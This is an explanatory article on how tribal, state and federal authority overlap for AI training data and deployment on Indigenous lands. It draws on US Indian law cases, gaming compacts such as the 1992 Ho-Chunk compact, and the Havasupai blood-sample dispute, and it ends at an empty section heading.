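# Overlapping Sovereign Claims over AI Training Data and Deployment on Indigenous Lands

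## Who governs what on Indigenous lands, and where AI enters

Indigenous peoples in several countries govern land and people that a national government, and often a state or province, also claims to govern. AI companies collect data about these peoples, build systems from it and sell those systems widely, often without an office or employee near the land. The resulting disputes concern both training data (the text, sound, images or measurements developers use to build an AI model) and deployment (putting a system to use, including the equipment it runs on and the people it reaches).

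The United States is the main case because it recognises tribes as governments. Gray, Satterfield and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding the next digital divide*, count 575 federally recognised tribal nations as of December 2025, each with its own government-to-government relationship with the federal government. Most of the law that a court would apply to an AI company on a reservation is much older than AI and comes from cases about a missionary, hunters and a hotel tax.

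### Tribal sovereignty and the power of Congress

Tribal sovereignty in American law is inherent, because tribes governed themselves before the United States existed and the treaties recognised that power without creating it. The classic statement is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1832 decision in *Worcester v. Georgia*. Georgia had prosecuted Samuel Worcester, a missionary, for living in Cherokee territory without a state licence. Chief Justice John Marshall held the Georgia law void, writing that the Cherokee Nation was "a distinct community occupying its own territory" where Georgia's laws had no force. The Cherokees had accepted American protection by treaty, but in Marshall's view a weak nation does not give up its right to govern itself by accepting a stronger nation's protection.

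Marshall's opinion also gave the federal government sole authority over dealings with the tribes. This excluded the states but did not settle how much power the federal government had over the tribes themselves. In *United States v. Kagama* (1886), the Supreme Court interpreted that power very broadly. It upheld the Major Crimes Act of 1885, under which federal courts try tribal members for serious crimes against one another on tribal land. The justices found no clause of the Constitution that clearly authorised the Act, so they relied on the supposed weakness of the tribes, which they called "wards of the nation". Later decisions developed this reasoning into the doctrine of plenary power, under which Congress can limit or remove almost any tribal power.

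The doctrine has critics on the Court. Justice Neil Gorsuch (2025), in *Veneno v. United States*, wrote that it "should make this Court blush". He argued that the Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce with tribes and the government make treaties with them, but that neither power covers a tribe's internal affairs. He could also cite a 2023 majority opinion, which said that Congress's authority over Indians "must derive from the Constitution, not the atmosphere". But Gorsuch was dissenting from a refusal to hear the case, only Justice Clarence Thomas joined him, and *Kagama* still stands. Under current law, Congress could therefore confirm tribal authority over data by statute or give that authority to the states, and no tribe could veto either.

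### Trust land, fee land and the Montana test

A tribe's power over outsiders depends heavily on who owns the land they are on. The United States holds legal title to trust land for the benefit of a tribe or its members. Fee land is owned outright, and inside many reservations the owner is often not a tribal member. This mix of ownership dates back to the General Allotment Act of 1887, which divided tribal landholdings into individual plots, many of which ended up with non-Indian buyers. Congress abandoned the policy in 1934 but left the earlier sales in place.

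The result is a checkerboard of land types. A tribe that wants to lay broadband cable across its own reservation may have to cross trust, allotted, fee and municipal parcels. Satterfield (2025) notes in the *Tribal Digital Sovereignty Guidebook* that each may need a different permission from a different authority.

The leading case on outsiders is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Montana v. United States*, decided in 1981. The Crow Tribe had banned hunting and fishing by non-members throughout its reservation. The justices readily agreed that it could do so on land that the tribe owned or that the United States held for it, and that it could instead let non-members in and charge them a fee. Fee land belonging to non-members was another matter. There the Court laid down a general rule that a tribe's inherent powers do not extend to the activities of non-members, with two exceptions:

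1. A tribe may regulate, "through taxation, licensing, or other means", non-members who enter consensual relationships with the tribe or its members. Commercial dealing, contracts and leases all qualify, and so do "other arrangements".
2. A tribe may exercise civil authority over what non-members do on fee land within its reservation when their conduct "threatens or has some direct effect" on the tribe's political integrity, its economic security, or its health or welfare.

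The Crow Tribe lost under both because people hunting on non-Indian fee land had made no agreement with the tribe, and the tribe had not alleged that they endangered its subsistence or welfare.

Twenty years later, in *Atkinson Trading Co. v. Shirley* (2001), the Navajo Nation also lost, in a case over its tax on guests of a hotel on non-Indian fee land inside its reservation. Leeds, Phillips and Bledsoe Downes, in *Proactive Solutions in Implementing Tribal Digital Sovereignty*, cite the case as a warning that tribes lose jurisdiction they fail to assert, and they urge tribes to pass digital codes quickly. FindLaw's summary of the ruling does not really support that reading. The Navajo Nation had asserted its power by passing the tax, and it lost because *Montana*'s general rule governs taxes on non-members on fee land. A tribal code on AI gives companies notice of the law and may help a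 tribe in court, but it cannot by itself bring a company within either of *Montana*'s exceptions.

*Montana* also concerned people who were physically on the reservation, and the opinion does not address companies with no physical presence there.

### Sovereign immunity

A tribe, like other governments, has sovereign immunity, which means nobody can sue it unless it consents or Congress allows the suit. This immunity covers tribal businesses as well as tribal councils. It stops a software vendor from suing a tribe, but it doesn't give the tribe power to make the vendor do anything.

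Tribal sovereign immunity also creates a bargaining problem, which Leeds and colleagues describe from the tribe's side. The contract may be unenforceable if the tribe refuses any waiver, but signing a broad one may give its immunity away. They advise a narrow waiver that names the exact claims, forum and remedies. States have their own immunity, and state universities often share it, which matters when a university archive holds a tribe's recordings.

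### Oklahoma after McGirt and Castro-Huerta

Oklahoma shows how these rules overlap on one territory. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress had never abolished the Muscogee (Creek) reservation, so the area was still "Indian country" for purposes of federal criminal law. That statutory term covers all land within a reservation, including parcels owned in fee. Oklahoma's criminal appeals court then applied the same reasoning to the Cherokee, Choctaw, Chickasaw and Seminole reservations. Together, these rulings meant that most of eastern Oklahoma, including Tulsa, was Indian country. About two million people live there, and the great majority are not Indians.

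Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court restored some of the state's jurisdiction in *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022). A non-Indian man in Tulsa who had severely neglected his Cherokee stepdaughter argued that after *McGirt* only the federal government could prosecute him. The Court held, five to four, that the state could too. The majority wrote that Indian country is "part of the State, not separate from the State". State jurisdiction applies there unless federal law displaces it (preemption) or it would unlawfully infringe on tribal self-government. Courts weigh tribal, federal and state interests to decide whether it would infringe.

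In *Worcester*, the Supreme Court presumed that state law stopped at the boundary of tribal territory. In *Castro-Huerta*, the Court said that a state has jurisdiction over all of its territory. *Castro-Huerta* is a criminal case, but a state could cite that language to support applying its own AI statute to a business on a reservation.

The state prosecutes crimes by non-Indians against other non-Indians. When the victim is Indian and the offender is not, the state and the federal government can both prosecute. Crimes by tribal citizens go mainly to federal and tribal courts. Tribes can try non-Indians only for some offences that Congress has opened to them.

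Civil law is less settled, and most regulation of AI would be civil. Alicia Stroble, a Muscogee citizen who worked for her tribe on trust land and lived on fee land inside the reservation, challenged Oklahoma's tax on her income (Illinois Lawyer Now, *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari in Stroble v. Oklahoma Tax Commission*, 2026). The Oklahoma Supreme Court ruled against her six to three in July 2025. It said she wanted it to extend *McGirt* "to civil and regulatory law" and replied, "This we cannot do" (quoted in OCPA, *U.S. Supreme Court declines tribal income-tax case, leaving Oklahoma ruling intact*). The law firm Hobbs Straus objects that *McGirt* itself acknowledged that many federal civil laws borrow the same definition of Indian country. The US Supreme Court relisted Stroble's petition for further conferences nine times, according to the Oklahoma Bar Journal (2026), and denied it without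 comment on 6 April 2026. A denial sets no precedent, so the Oklahoma ruling is binding only in Oklahoma.

Other questions of jurisdiction in Oklahoma are still in court. In October 2026 a federal court ruled two to one against the Pawnee Nation and upheld the Environmental Protection Agency's authority over tribal lands in the state (Wild, 2026, *Court Upholds Environmental Protection Agency's Authority Over Tribal Lands in Oklahoma*). A judge has let tribes proceed with suits against state officials who require tribal citizens to buy state hunting and fishing licences for reservation land (Law360, *Okla. Tribes' Hunting Rights Suits Can Fire Away, Judge Says*). A federal appeals court scheduled arguments for 17 November 2026 on whether the Osage reservation still exists and on the Muscogee Nation's authority over citizens of other tribes (Pablo, 2026, *U.S. appeals court to hear two major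 Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases*).

### Where AI touches these powers

Questions of tribal authority over AI arise when someone collects data, when a developer trains a model on it, when a company offers the finished system to people on the land, and when someone builds the equipment there.

A tribe's authority is strongest over data collection, provided that the collector has to come onto its land. The tribe can refuse entry to a researcher who wants to record elders on trust land, or set terms, as it can with the hunter in *Montana*. But much collection needs no visit, because developers copy text and sound from websites and digitised archives. Tribal staff can also give data away unintentionally. Gray and colleagues warn that what a user types into a public AI program can be used for further training, although in practice that depends on the service and its settings.

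Training changes the legal problem because the model will still work if the developer later deletes every recording. A model is a very large set of numbers, often billions. Training software feeds the model an example, compares its output with the output the developer wanted, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across the whole collection.

All of this happens wherever the computers are, usually far from the reservation. A rule that depends on who owns a parcel inside the reservation is hard to apply once the copies have left. The developer also cannot return the data the way a museum can return a wax cylinder, because no part of a model corresponds to one recording. The effect of each example is spread over numbers that every other example has also shaped. Models sometimes memorise passages and repeat them, which is a separate problem. The sure remedy is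 to destroy the model or retrain it without the disputed material. Researchers have cheaper techniques for making a model "unlearn" something, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains.

Contracts do not yet fully address AI models trained on tribal data. The model health-technology clause that Leeds and colleagues offer to tribes requires a vendor to return all tribal data within 30 days of the contract's end and to certify within 45 days that it has destroyed all copies, backups and "derivatives". It also provides that the tribe owns algorithmic outputs. It does not mention AI models trained on the data, so a vendor could argue that such a model is neither a copy nor an output.

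The third point of contact is the service itself. Sometimes the tribe is the customer, as when the Cherokee Nation used Microsoft Copilot to build a legal tool that brings together its court decisions and its chiefs' executive orders. The tribe then has a contract with the company, which is the clearest kind of consensual relationship. More often, people on the reservation use the same services as everyone else, and the tribe may have no agreement with the company. According to an account that Gray and colleagues relay from a September 2025 conference, a fluent Navajo speaker who tested ChatGPT found that it confidently produced words that do not exist in Navajo. Such errors harm people learning the language. *Montana*'s wording extends to dealings with individual members, so a member's own account with a service gives the tribe at least an argument for authority over the company.

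The company still needs land for fibre cables, towers and data centres. A data centre also needs power, water and permits, all of which a tribe may be able to withhold. But the wording of an easement can weaken the tribe's jurisdiction over the land. In *Strate v. A-1 Contractors* (1997), the Supreme Court treated a state highway across trust land as if it were non-Indian fee land because the tribe had kept no right to control who used it. Leeds and colleagues therefore want every easement to state that the tribe keeps full regulatory jurisdiction, including over the data that passes through the cable.

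### One recording and five overlapping claims

Suppose that in 1974 a linguist from a state university recorded an elder telling a story at her home on trust land. The tape went into the university's archive. Decades later the archive put it online, and a company in another state downloaded it, along with thousands of others, to build a speech model. The early part of this hypothetical is ordinary. Gray and colleagues recount that a visiting researcher recorded the Passamaquoddy language in 1890, that the recording ended up in the Peabody Museum in Massachusetts, and that the tribe regained access to it only in the 1980s.

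The tribe's dispute with the company is the most obvious one, but it is legally weak. The company signed nothing with the tribe and did its work elsewhere. That leaves *Montana*'s second exception, which the Court wrote for conduct on fee land inside a reservation. If the company later sells the tribe a language app, the two will have a contract, but probably on the company's form. Leeds and colleagues point out that, in their standard terms, vendors choose the law of a state such as Delaware or California and claim rights in "derivative data".

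The tribe's dispute with the state is over the tape. The university regards it as part of a state collection, governed by state law, and may be immune if the tribe sues for its return. The tribe says that its own law governed the recording from the moment it was made, on trust land, and continued to apply wherever the recording was taken.

Federal copyright law gives the national government a role. Congress designed it around individual owners and commercial use, and it does not readily cover a story that a whole people holds in common. Federal agencies also hold tribal data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, tribes learned that sensitive information they had given the Treasury to obtain relief funds had leaked to other agencies.

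The elder agreed to the recording and may have signed a release. Leeds and colleagues hold that a single citizen cannot authorise uses that affect her entire nation, since a recording may contain expressions that custom restricts, just as one person's genetic data reveals something about all her relatives. That is a good reason for collective consent, but a council that can veto the release of a story can also silence a member who wants her voice heard. Tribal power over members is much firmer than tribal power over outsiders, so a tribal law could well bind the elder, but it would not affect the copy in the archive.

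Finally, the language may belong to more than one tribe. Lakota, for instance, has speakers on several reservations, each with its own government. One council might license the recordings while another refuses, and a model trained with the first council's permission would still produce the second's language. Neither could easily sue the other, because each has sovereign immunity.

### Canada, New Zealand and Australia

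Indigenous authority has a different legal basis in other countries. Section 35 of Canada's Constitution Act, 1982 recognises and affirms existing Aboriginal and treaty rights. Some First Nations make laws under modern treaties and self-government agreements, others under the federal Indian Act. In New Zealand, Māori claims rest largely on the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, which courts enforce mainly where Parliament has written it into a statute, and there are no reservations with their own jurisdiction. Australia's High Court recognised native title in *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* in 1992. Native title is a right in land and waters and carries no general power to govern, and the national government has never signed a treaty with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples. So in New Zealand and Australia, a dispute over an AI company will seldom be about which government rules a given parcel.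 Indigenous organisations in all three countries have instead put much of their effort into their own data principles, several of which Satterfield lists as models for American tribes.

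## How gaming compacts divided authority between tribes and states, from 1987

People who propose AI agreements between tribes and states usually model them on gaming compacts. A tribal-state compact is a negotiated agreement that settles which government regulates an activity, and how. Congress introduced compacts for casino gambling in 1988, a year after two small tribes won a Supreme Court case that left states with very little say over gambling on reservations.

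### California v. Cabazon Band

In the 1980s the Cabazon and Morongo Bands of Mission Indians ran bingo halls on their reservations in Riverside County, California. The Cabazon Band, which had 25 enrolled members, also ran a card club. Most of the players were non-Indians from off the reservations, and the games were the bands' only source of income. California allowed bingo only when unpaid members of a charity ran it and no prize exceeded $250. The bands admitted breaking both rules.

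California relied mainly on Public Law 280 to justify enforcing its bingo statute on reservations. In that 1953 law, Congress gave six states broad power to prosecute crimes on reservations but no general power to regulate there. In *California v. Cabazon Band of Mission Indians* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court therefore had to decide whether the bingo statute was criminal or regulatory. Under a test the Court accepted from the lower courts, a state can use Public Law 280 to enforce a law on a reservation if the law generally prohibits some conduct, but not if it permits the conduct subject to rules, even when breaking those rules is a crime. California ran its own lottery, allowed betting on horses and did not dispute that more than 400 card rooms operated in the state. The Court concluded that California regulated gambling rather than prohibiting it.

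The justices then weighed the state's interests against the tribal and federal ones. Federal agencies had helped finance tribal bingo halls, and the Interior Department had approved the bands' gambling ordinances. The only interest California named was keeping out organised crime, and it did not allege that any criminals were involved in the bands' games. The justices ruled against the state by six votes to three.

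California also argued that the bands were only selling outsiders an exemption from state law. That argument had worked in 1980 against tribal shops that sold untaxed cigarettes to non-Indians. The Court rejected it here because the bands had built their own halls, where customers spent hours, and so were "generating value on the reservations". A tribe that housed an outside company's servers mainly to help it avoid state AI rules would face the same argument.

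Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought a state could enforce its gambling laws on reservations until Congress decided otherwise. He warned that the majority's reasoning would also protect cockfighting and brothels. The majority replied that nothing in its opinion allowed either.

### The Indian Gaming Regulatory Act

States then lobbied Congress for a role, according to the Brookings Institution, and in October 1988 Congress passed the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act (IGRA). The Act covers "Indian lands", meaning all land within a reservation, including fee land, plus trust or restricted land elsewhere over which a tribe exercises governmental power. For gambling, Congress thus largely avoided the distinction between fee land and other reservation land that had decided *Montana* against the Crow Tribe.

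The Indian Gaming Regulatory Act sorts gambling into three classes. It also created the National Indian Gaming Commission, a federal agency.

| Class | Games | Who regulates |
|---|---|---|
| I | Traditional games at ceremonies, and social games for prizes of minimal value | The tribe alone |
| II | Bingo and similar games, and card games without a house bank where state law allows them | The tribe, with oversight by the Commission |
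| III | Everything else, including slot machines, blackjack, roulette and sports betting | The tribe and the state, as their compact provides |

Class III gambling is lawful on Indian lands only if the tribe has authorised it, the state permits such gambling "for any purpose by any person, organization, or entity", and a compact is in effect. The second condition builds on the *Cabazon* test and can be met even if the state permits such gambling only for limited purposes. Connecticut let charities hold casino nights, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that the state therefore had to negotiate with the Mashantucket Pequot Tribe over a casino.

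### How a tribe obtains a compact

The procedure, in *Title 25—Indians*, of the U.S. Code, has four main steps:

1. The tribe's governing body adopts a gaming ordinance and sends it to the Commission's chair, who has 90 days to act and must approve it if it meets the Act's requirements. The tribe must own the gaming itself, check the backgrounds of key staff and pay for annual outside audits. It may spend the net revenue only on tribal government, its members' welfare, economic development, charity or local government.
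2. The tribe asks the state to negotiate. The state must do so in good faith.
3. The two governments agree on terms, within a list of permitted subjects.
4. The Secretary of the Interior has 45 days to approve the compact or reject it. The Secretary may reject it only for breaking IGRA, other federal law or the government's trust obligations to Indians. If the 45 days run out, the compact counts as approved so far as it is consistent with the Act.

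A compact may settle which tribal and state laws apply to the gambling, as far as licensing and regulation require, and which government enforces them. It may also set operating standards, remedies for breach, a tribal tax comparable to the state's own, and a charge to cover the state's regulatory costs. Any other subjects must be "directly related to the operation of gaming activities". A federal appeals court enforced that limit in 2022, when it found that California had bargained in bad faith by insisting on terms about family law, environmental regulation and injury claims that went beyond gaming. Under the same limit, a state or tribe could not simply add terms on language data to a casino compact.

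According to the Congressional Research Service's *Indian Gaming*, Congress expected some states to stonewall, so it let a tribe that had waited 180 days sue the state in federal court. Once the tribe produced evidence that the state had not answered in good faith, the state had to prove otherwise, and the judge had to count any demand to tax the tribe directly as evidence of bad faith. A state that lost had 60 days to conclude a compact. If it did not, each side gave a mediator its last best offer and the mediator chose one. If the state rejected the mediator's choice, the Secretary of the Interior would write rules under which the tribe could open its casino without a compact.

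The Lac du Flambeau Band in Wisconsin used this remedy. In 1991 a federal court ordered the state to negotiate, and in January 1992 the mediator chose a compact, according to the State of Wisconsin's *LDF Compact*. The mediator picked the state's offer, so the lawsuit got the band a casino agreement on Wisconsin's terms.

### The Ho-Chunk compact of 1992

The Ho-Chunk Nation has about 17 square miles of trust land scattered over 14 Wisconsin counties, as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin noted in *Ho-Chunk Nation v. Kalshi Inc* (2026). The Nation, then called the Wisconsin Winnebago Tribe, signed its *Gaming Compact of 1992* with the State of Wisconsin on 11 June 1992. The U.S. Department of the Interior received the compact on 19 June and responded on 30 July, four days before its deadline.

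The 1992 compact allowed slot machines (including video versions), blackjack and pull-tab tickets. Players had to be on the tribe's land, and the tribe could not take bets by telephone or post from people elsewhere. But the tribe and the state agreed that accounting, monitoring and computing were "incidental" and could take place off the land. Judges have since had to decide whether the player's location, rather than the computer's, also determines where online betting takes place.

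The tribe ran the casinos, investigated its own employees and decided whom to hire. Its governing committee could waive a past conviction if the applicant showed rehabilitation. Any supplier with a gaming contract worth more than $10,000 a year needed a certificate from the state Lottery Board, which could refuse firms with felony, gambling or fraud convictions in the previous ten years. The Board had to send the tribe a copy of each application and ask for its opinion, and the tribe could appeal a refusal.

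The rules for machines come closest to regulating software. Before the tribe could install a new model, a laboratory that both governments accepted had to test it, and the manufacturer had to supply the source code. The laboratory also had to certify any later change to how the machine worked. Because the parties expected technology to change, they let the Lottery's director and the tribe's committee revise the technical standards by agreement, without reopening the compact.

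The tribe had to keep its gaming records for seven years, and the state could inspect and copy them. At the tribe's insistence, Wisconsin promised not to disclose the records to the public except where a court case about the compact required it, and the parties agreed that this promise overrode the state's public records law. Because of this promise, the Wisconsin Division of Gaming's *2024-2025 Annual Report* still gives casino revenue only as a total for all the tribes. The clause is a useful precedent for data agreements because it gives a regulator access to a tribe's data without making the data public.

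State agents could enter the casinos without notice or a warrant, though a tribal official had to accompany them. Wisconsin gained the power to prosecute illegal gambling on tribal land, but not to prosecute people whom the tribe had authorised to run the permitted games. The tribe enforced its own gaming code. The compact left civil jurisdiction mostly unchanged, and both governments generally kept their immunity. To make the compact enforceable despite that immunity, they agreed that each could sue the other's officials in federal court for an order to comply in future, but not for damages.

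As compensation, Wisconsin at first received $25,000 a year. Once every tribe in the state that wanted a compact had one, the tribes would pay a combined $350,000 a year, divided according to how much gamblers wagered at each tribe's casinos.

The compact ran for seven years and then renewed automatically every five years unless either side objected. If Wisconsin objected and the two sides could not agree on a new compact, the tribe could keep its Class III games open only by suing the state under IGRA, which kept the old compact in force during the proceedings.

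### Seminole Tribe v. Florida

In 1996, the Supreme Court took away tribes' right to sue states for refusing to negotiate over casino games. The Seminole Tribe had sued Florida and its governor under the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act. In *Seminole Tribe of Florida v. Florida*, the Court ruled five to four that the Constitution protects states from such suits and that Congress cannot remove that protection through its power over commerce with tribes. The Court also ruled that the tribe could not sue the governor instead, because the Act already set out a detailed remedy. The Ho-Chunk Nation had sued Wisconsin's governor, Tommy Thompson, in *Wisconsin Winnebago Nation v. Thompson* (1993), before the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin.

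Congress can remove a tribe's immunity from suit by statute, but it can't use its power over Indian affairs to remove a state's. The rest of IGRA stayed in force, so a tribe still needed a compact for Class III games but could no longer force an unwilling state to negotiate.

The Interior Department tried to fill the gap in 1999 with rules that let a tribe whose suit failed because of state immunity ask the Secretary directly for permission to open a casino. Texas and New Mexico challenged the rules, and federal appeals courts held in 2007 and 2017 that the department had no power to make them. The courts reasoned that Congress had let the Secretary step in only after a judge had found bad faith and a mediator had chosen a compact. The rules remain formally available outside the states those two courts cover.

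Some states have consented to be sued. California did so by statute, so tribes there have still been able to sue it and win. In states that have not consented, a tribe depends on the state's wish to make a deal, and the state usually wants money.

### Payments for exclusivity

IGRA gives states no authority to tax tribal gaming. A state cannot demand any tax or fee beyond the charge for regulatory costs, and it cannot use its lack of power to impose one as a reason to refuse to negotiate. Yet many states now receive a percentage of casino revenue.

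*Tribal Gaming in Wisconsin* (Murphy, 2023) explains that federal officials do not treat a tribe's payments to a state as a tax if the tribe gets something valuable in return, usually the exclusive right to offer certain games in the state. Under Wisconsin's compacts, a tribe can stop paying its percentage if the state lets anyone other than a tribe or the state lottery run slot machines or other Class III games. Some compacts would also require the state to refund earlier payments. Oklahoma has written the bargain into a standard contract that any tribe can sign, the *Model Tribal Gaming Compact* (Oklahoma Statutes, 2023), which calls the money "exclusivity payments".

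The Interior Department looks for a meaningful concession by the state that brings the tribe a substantial economic benefit. In 2003 the Forest County Potawatomi agreed to pay Wisconsin more than $34 million in 2004 and $43 million in 2005, then between 6% and 8% of their net winnings, in return for new games and exclusivity. In a letter that the Bureau of Indian Affairs publishes, federal officials wrote that they were "uncertain" whether the added games were worth the price. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that California had in effect demanded a tax from the Rincon Band, because the state constitution already provided the exclusivity on offer.

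The Ho-Chunk Nation's payments also rose steeply. Murphy counts $119.5 million in lump sums from the Nation between the 1999–2000 and 2014–15 budget years, compared with its share of $350,000 a year under the original terms. The original compact was due to expire in 1999, three years after *Seminole Tribe* had made the tribe's fallback lawsuit nearly useless. The ruling probably strengthened Wisconsin's bargaining position, but a 2003 amendment also gave the Nation more games, longer hours and a compact with no end date.

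That amendment soon failed because the state supreme court ruled, in a case about the Potawatomi, that the governor needed the legislature's approval for such terms. The Nation stopped paying under the amendment, and the two sides eventually settled for $60 million in back payments and a rate of up to 5.5% of revenue. The dispute suggests that a tribe negotiating with a governor needs to know whether the governor can bind the state.

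Exclusivity can also set tribes against one another. The Potawatomi withheld their payment in 2014 because the Menominee might open a rival casino in Kenosha. The Stockbridge-Munsee Band stopped paying in 2017, arguing that Wisconsin had broken their compact by letting the Ho-Chunk Nation expand a nearby casino.

The tribes' payments to the state now far exceed the cost of regulation. In the 2025 fiscal year the tribes shared $72.8 million with Wisconsin, according to the Division of Gaming, although some of that covered payments left over from the pandemic. The state budgeted about $2.1 million to oversee tribal gaming.

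### Michigan v. Bay Mills and gaming off Indian lands

IGRA applies only on Indian lands, which can leave a gap in a state's powers. The Bay Mills Indian Community, a tribe in Michigan, bought land about 125 miles from its reservation and opened a casino there in 2010. Michigan sued the tribe to close the casino, arguing that the site was not Indian land and that the casino was therefore illegal under state law.

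In *Michigan v. Bay Mills Indian Community* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that tribal immunity barred Michigan's suit over a tribal casino. IGRA lets a state sue a tribe over Class III gaming that breaches a compact, but only if the gaming takes place on Indian lands, and Michigan claimed that this casino was outside them. To bring the suit within IGRA, the state argued that the tribe had authorised and licensed the casino from its reservation. The Court held that "gaming activity" in the Act means the gambling itself, which took place in the casino, and not the administrative work behind it. That reading matters for any service that a company runs from one place and people use in another, and lawyers have since argued over what it means for bets placed by phone.

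Michigan could still enforce its law against a casino off the reservation. It could refuse a licence, prosecute the people running the casino or sue tribal officials for an injunction. It could also have bargained for a waiver of the tribe's immunity in the compact. The Ho-Chunk compact's clause on suits against officials dealt with much the same problem 22 years earlier.

### What tribes gained and what they gave up

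Tribal gaming brought in a record $46.2 billion in fiscal year 2025, 5.3% more than the year before, according to the National Indian Gaming Commission's *FY 2025 Gross Gaming Revenue* (2026). This is the amount wagered minus the winnings paid to players, before the casinos' costs, and it includes Class II games, which need no compact. The revenue came from 545 operations run by 246 tribes, fewer than half of all federally recognised tribes.

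About 9% of gaming operations earned 56% of the revenue, and averaged roughly $500 million each. The smallest 54% earned about 5%, and averaged roughly $7.5 million each. Location explains much of the gap. The 88 operations in the Commission's Sacramento region earned $12.6 billion, while the 44 in its Rapid City region earned $0.4 billion.

The Brookings Institution views gaming favourably. It describes gaming as a substitute for taxes, which tribes struggle to raise because much of their land is in trust and they have limited power to tax outsiders, as the Navajo Nation found with its hotel tax. It reports that the real income of Native people on reservations has grown by 63% since the 1990 census, and that poverty among reservation families with children fell from more than 47% in 1989 to 27% by 2018. Tribes also took over federal programmes and built up their own courts over the same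 years, so gaming cannot explain all the improvement. Brookings notes that only a minority of tribes profit significantly from gaming.

Supporters can also point out that Wisconsin, in its compact with the Ho-Chunk Nation, acknowledged the tribe as "a sovereign government" and negotiated with it as one. The state had to accept the tribe's own gaming code as part of the deal.

After the U.S. Supreme Court decided *California v. Cabazon Band of Mission Indians* in 1987, a tribe in a state that regulated gambling but did not prohibit it could offer the same games without the state's consent. Critics object that IGRA, passed in 1988, pushed tribes into dealing with the states, which *Worcester* had shut out of tribal affairs. The Cherokee scholar Jeff Corntassel called the new policy "forced federalism", as Jace Weaver recounts in an introduction to an edited text of *Cabazon*. Some tribes went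 to court to have IGRA struck down as an attack on their sovereignty. In the Act's findings, Congress recognised tribes' "exclusive right" to regulate gambling that neither federal law nor the state prohibits, yet it made the most profitable kind depend on a state's agreement.

The critics' account leaves out slot machines. A 1951 federal law banned them in Indian country, and *Cabazon* did not change that. IGRA lifted the ban for tribes with compacts in states where the machines are legal, so compacts gave tribes something valuable that they did not already have. The critics have a stronger case on table games, especially since 1996, when the Supreme Court struck down the means Congress had given tribes to force reluctant states to bargain. Congress had provided it in exchange for requiring tribes to seek the states' agreement, and the Court left that requirement in place.

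## Disputes over genetic samples and genomic data, from 1989

Gaming compacts work partly because a casino stays on Indian lands, but researchers usually take blood samples elsewhere. Several Indigenous peoples have learned years later that researchers were using their blood for studies nobody had mentioned to them. Using samples or data for a purpose other than the one people gave them for is called secondary use. Much AI training data also comes from secondary use, so the disputes over blood are a close precedent for those over AI.

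### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai Tribe had about 650 registered members in 2010, and its main village is at the bottom of the Grand Canyon in Arizona. The fullest public account of its dispute with Arizona State University (ASU) is the Arizona Court of Appeals' opinion in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008). In 1989 a tribal member asked John Martin, an ASU anthropologist who had studied the tribe since 1963, to look into an apparent epidemic of diabetes. Martin brought in Therese Markow, a geneticist who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her the Havasupai would probably not be interested in that, though he did not rule it out. Almost immediately, she prepared a grant application to study schizophrenia in the tribe, and she got the grant.

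The researchers presented the diabetes project to the Tribal Council in March 1990. *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (Burger, 2009) recounts allegations that the researchers never told the council about any other research. Between 1990 and 1992, they took blood from more than 200 people. In exchange, ASU let 15 tribal members attend some summer courses free.

In November 1991, Markow reported that tribal members differed too little genetically for her to link diabetes to their genes, and the researchers concluded that the disease was spreading too fast to be genetic. But scientists at ASU, the University of Arizona and elsewhere kept using the samples and published on schizophrenia, inbreeding, and ancient migrations from Asia to North America. The journalist Jana Bommersbach reported that, by the tribe's count, the work produced about two dozen papers and eight graduate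 students earned degrees from it.

The migration research contradicted the Havasupai belief that they originated in the Grand Canyon. The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon* describes this origin as the source of the tribe's sovereignty and of its claim to guard the canyon. American law does not require such an origin for sovereignty, since the reasoning in *Worcester* depends only on tribes having governed themselves before the United States existed. The research harmed the tribe's religion and its account of itself, and a court would have found that harm hard to value.

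Martin learned in 2002 that the research had continued, and he complained to ASU the next year. In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a tribal member, attended a graduate student's dissertation defence and asked how he had obtained the donors' permission, but she did not get a clear answer. In May the tribe banished ASU, its professors and its employees from the reservation. Keeping outsiders off its land is a tribe's strongest power over them, but the blood was already in laboratories elsewhere.

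Tilousi and 51 other members sued in February 2004, and the tribe sued in March. In letters that March, the individuals offered to settle for $10 million and the tribe for $50 million. A federal court dismissed the claims the tribe brought as *parens patriae*, a government suing on behalf of its people, but let it pursue its own claims for fraud, negligence, trespass and breach of fiduciary duty. An Arizona trial court then dismissed both suits because the plaintiffs' letters to the state had not given facts to support the sums they demanded. The appeals court reinstated the suits in November 2008, ruling only on issues about the letters.

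The parties settled in April 2010. Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010) gives the payment as $700,000 to 41 tribal members, an average of about $17,000 each. In 2003 their lawyer had asked for $45,000 per client. In a joint statement, the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) announced that the tribe would get the blood back, that the university had formally apologised, and that members could receive scholarships at the state's three public universities. Phoenix New Times' *Havasupai Tribe Win Nice Settlement From ASU In Scandalous Blood-Sample Case* reported that the university would also return the research data and would fund a clinic and a high school. The joint statement does not mention data, and it commits ASU and the tribe only to looking for outside money for the two buildings.

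### What the settlement did not decide

No court ruled on whether the researchers had broken the law. The main disagreement was over consent. Markow denied doing anything wrong. The form that donors signed referred broadly to the causes of behavioural and medical disorders, which literally includes schizophrenia but does not seem to include migration across the Bering Strait. The tribe relied on what the researchers had said to its council and members. A trial would have had to settle whether the form or these statements defined what the donors had permitted.

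The settlement also left open whether a tribe has rights in its members' blood separate from those of each donor. The money went to individuals. The tribe recovered the samples by agreement, so no judge ruled on who owned them. The announced terms did not include withdrawing any of the papers. A tribe that found its members' DNA in an AI company's training data could cite the Havasupai case as a warning about bad publicity, but not as legal precedent.

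### The Nuu-chah-nulth, the Hagahai and the Human Genome Diversity Project

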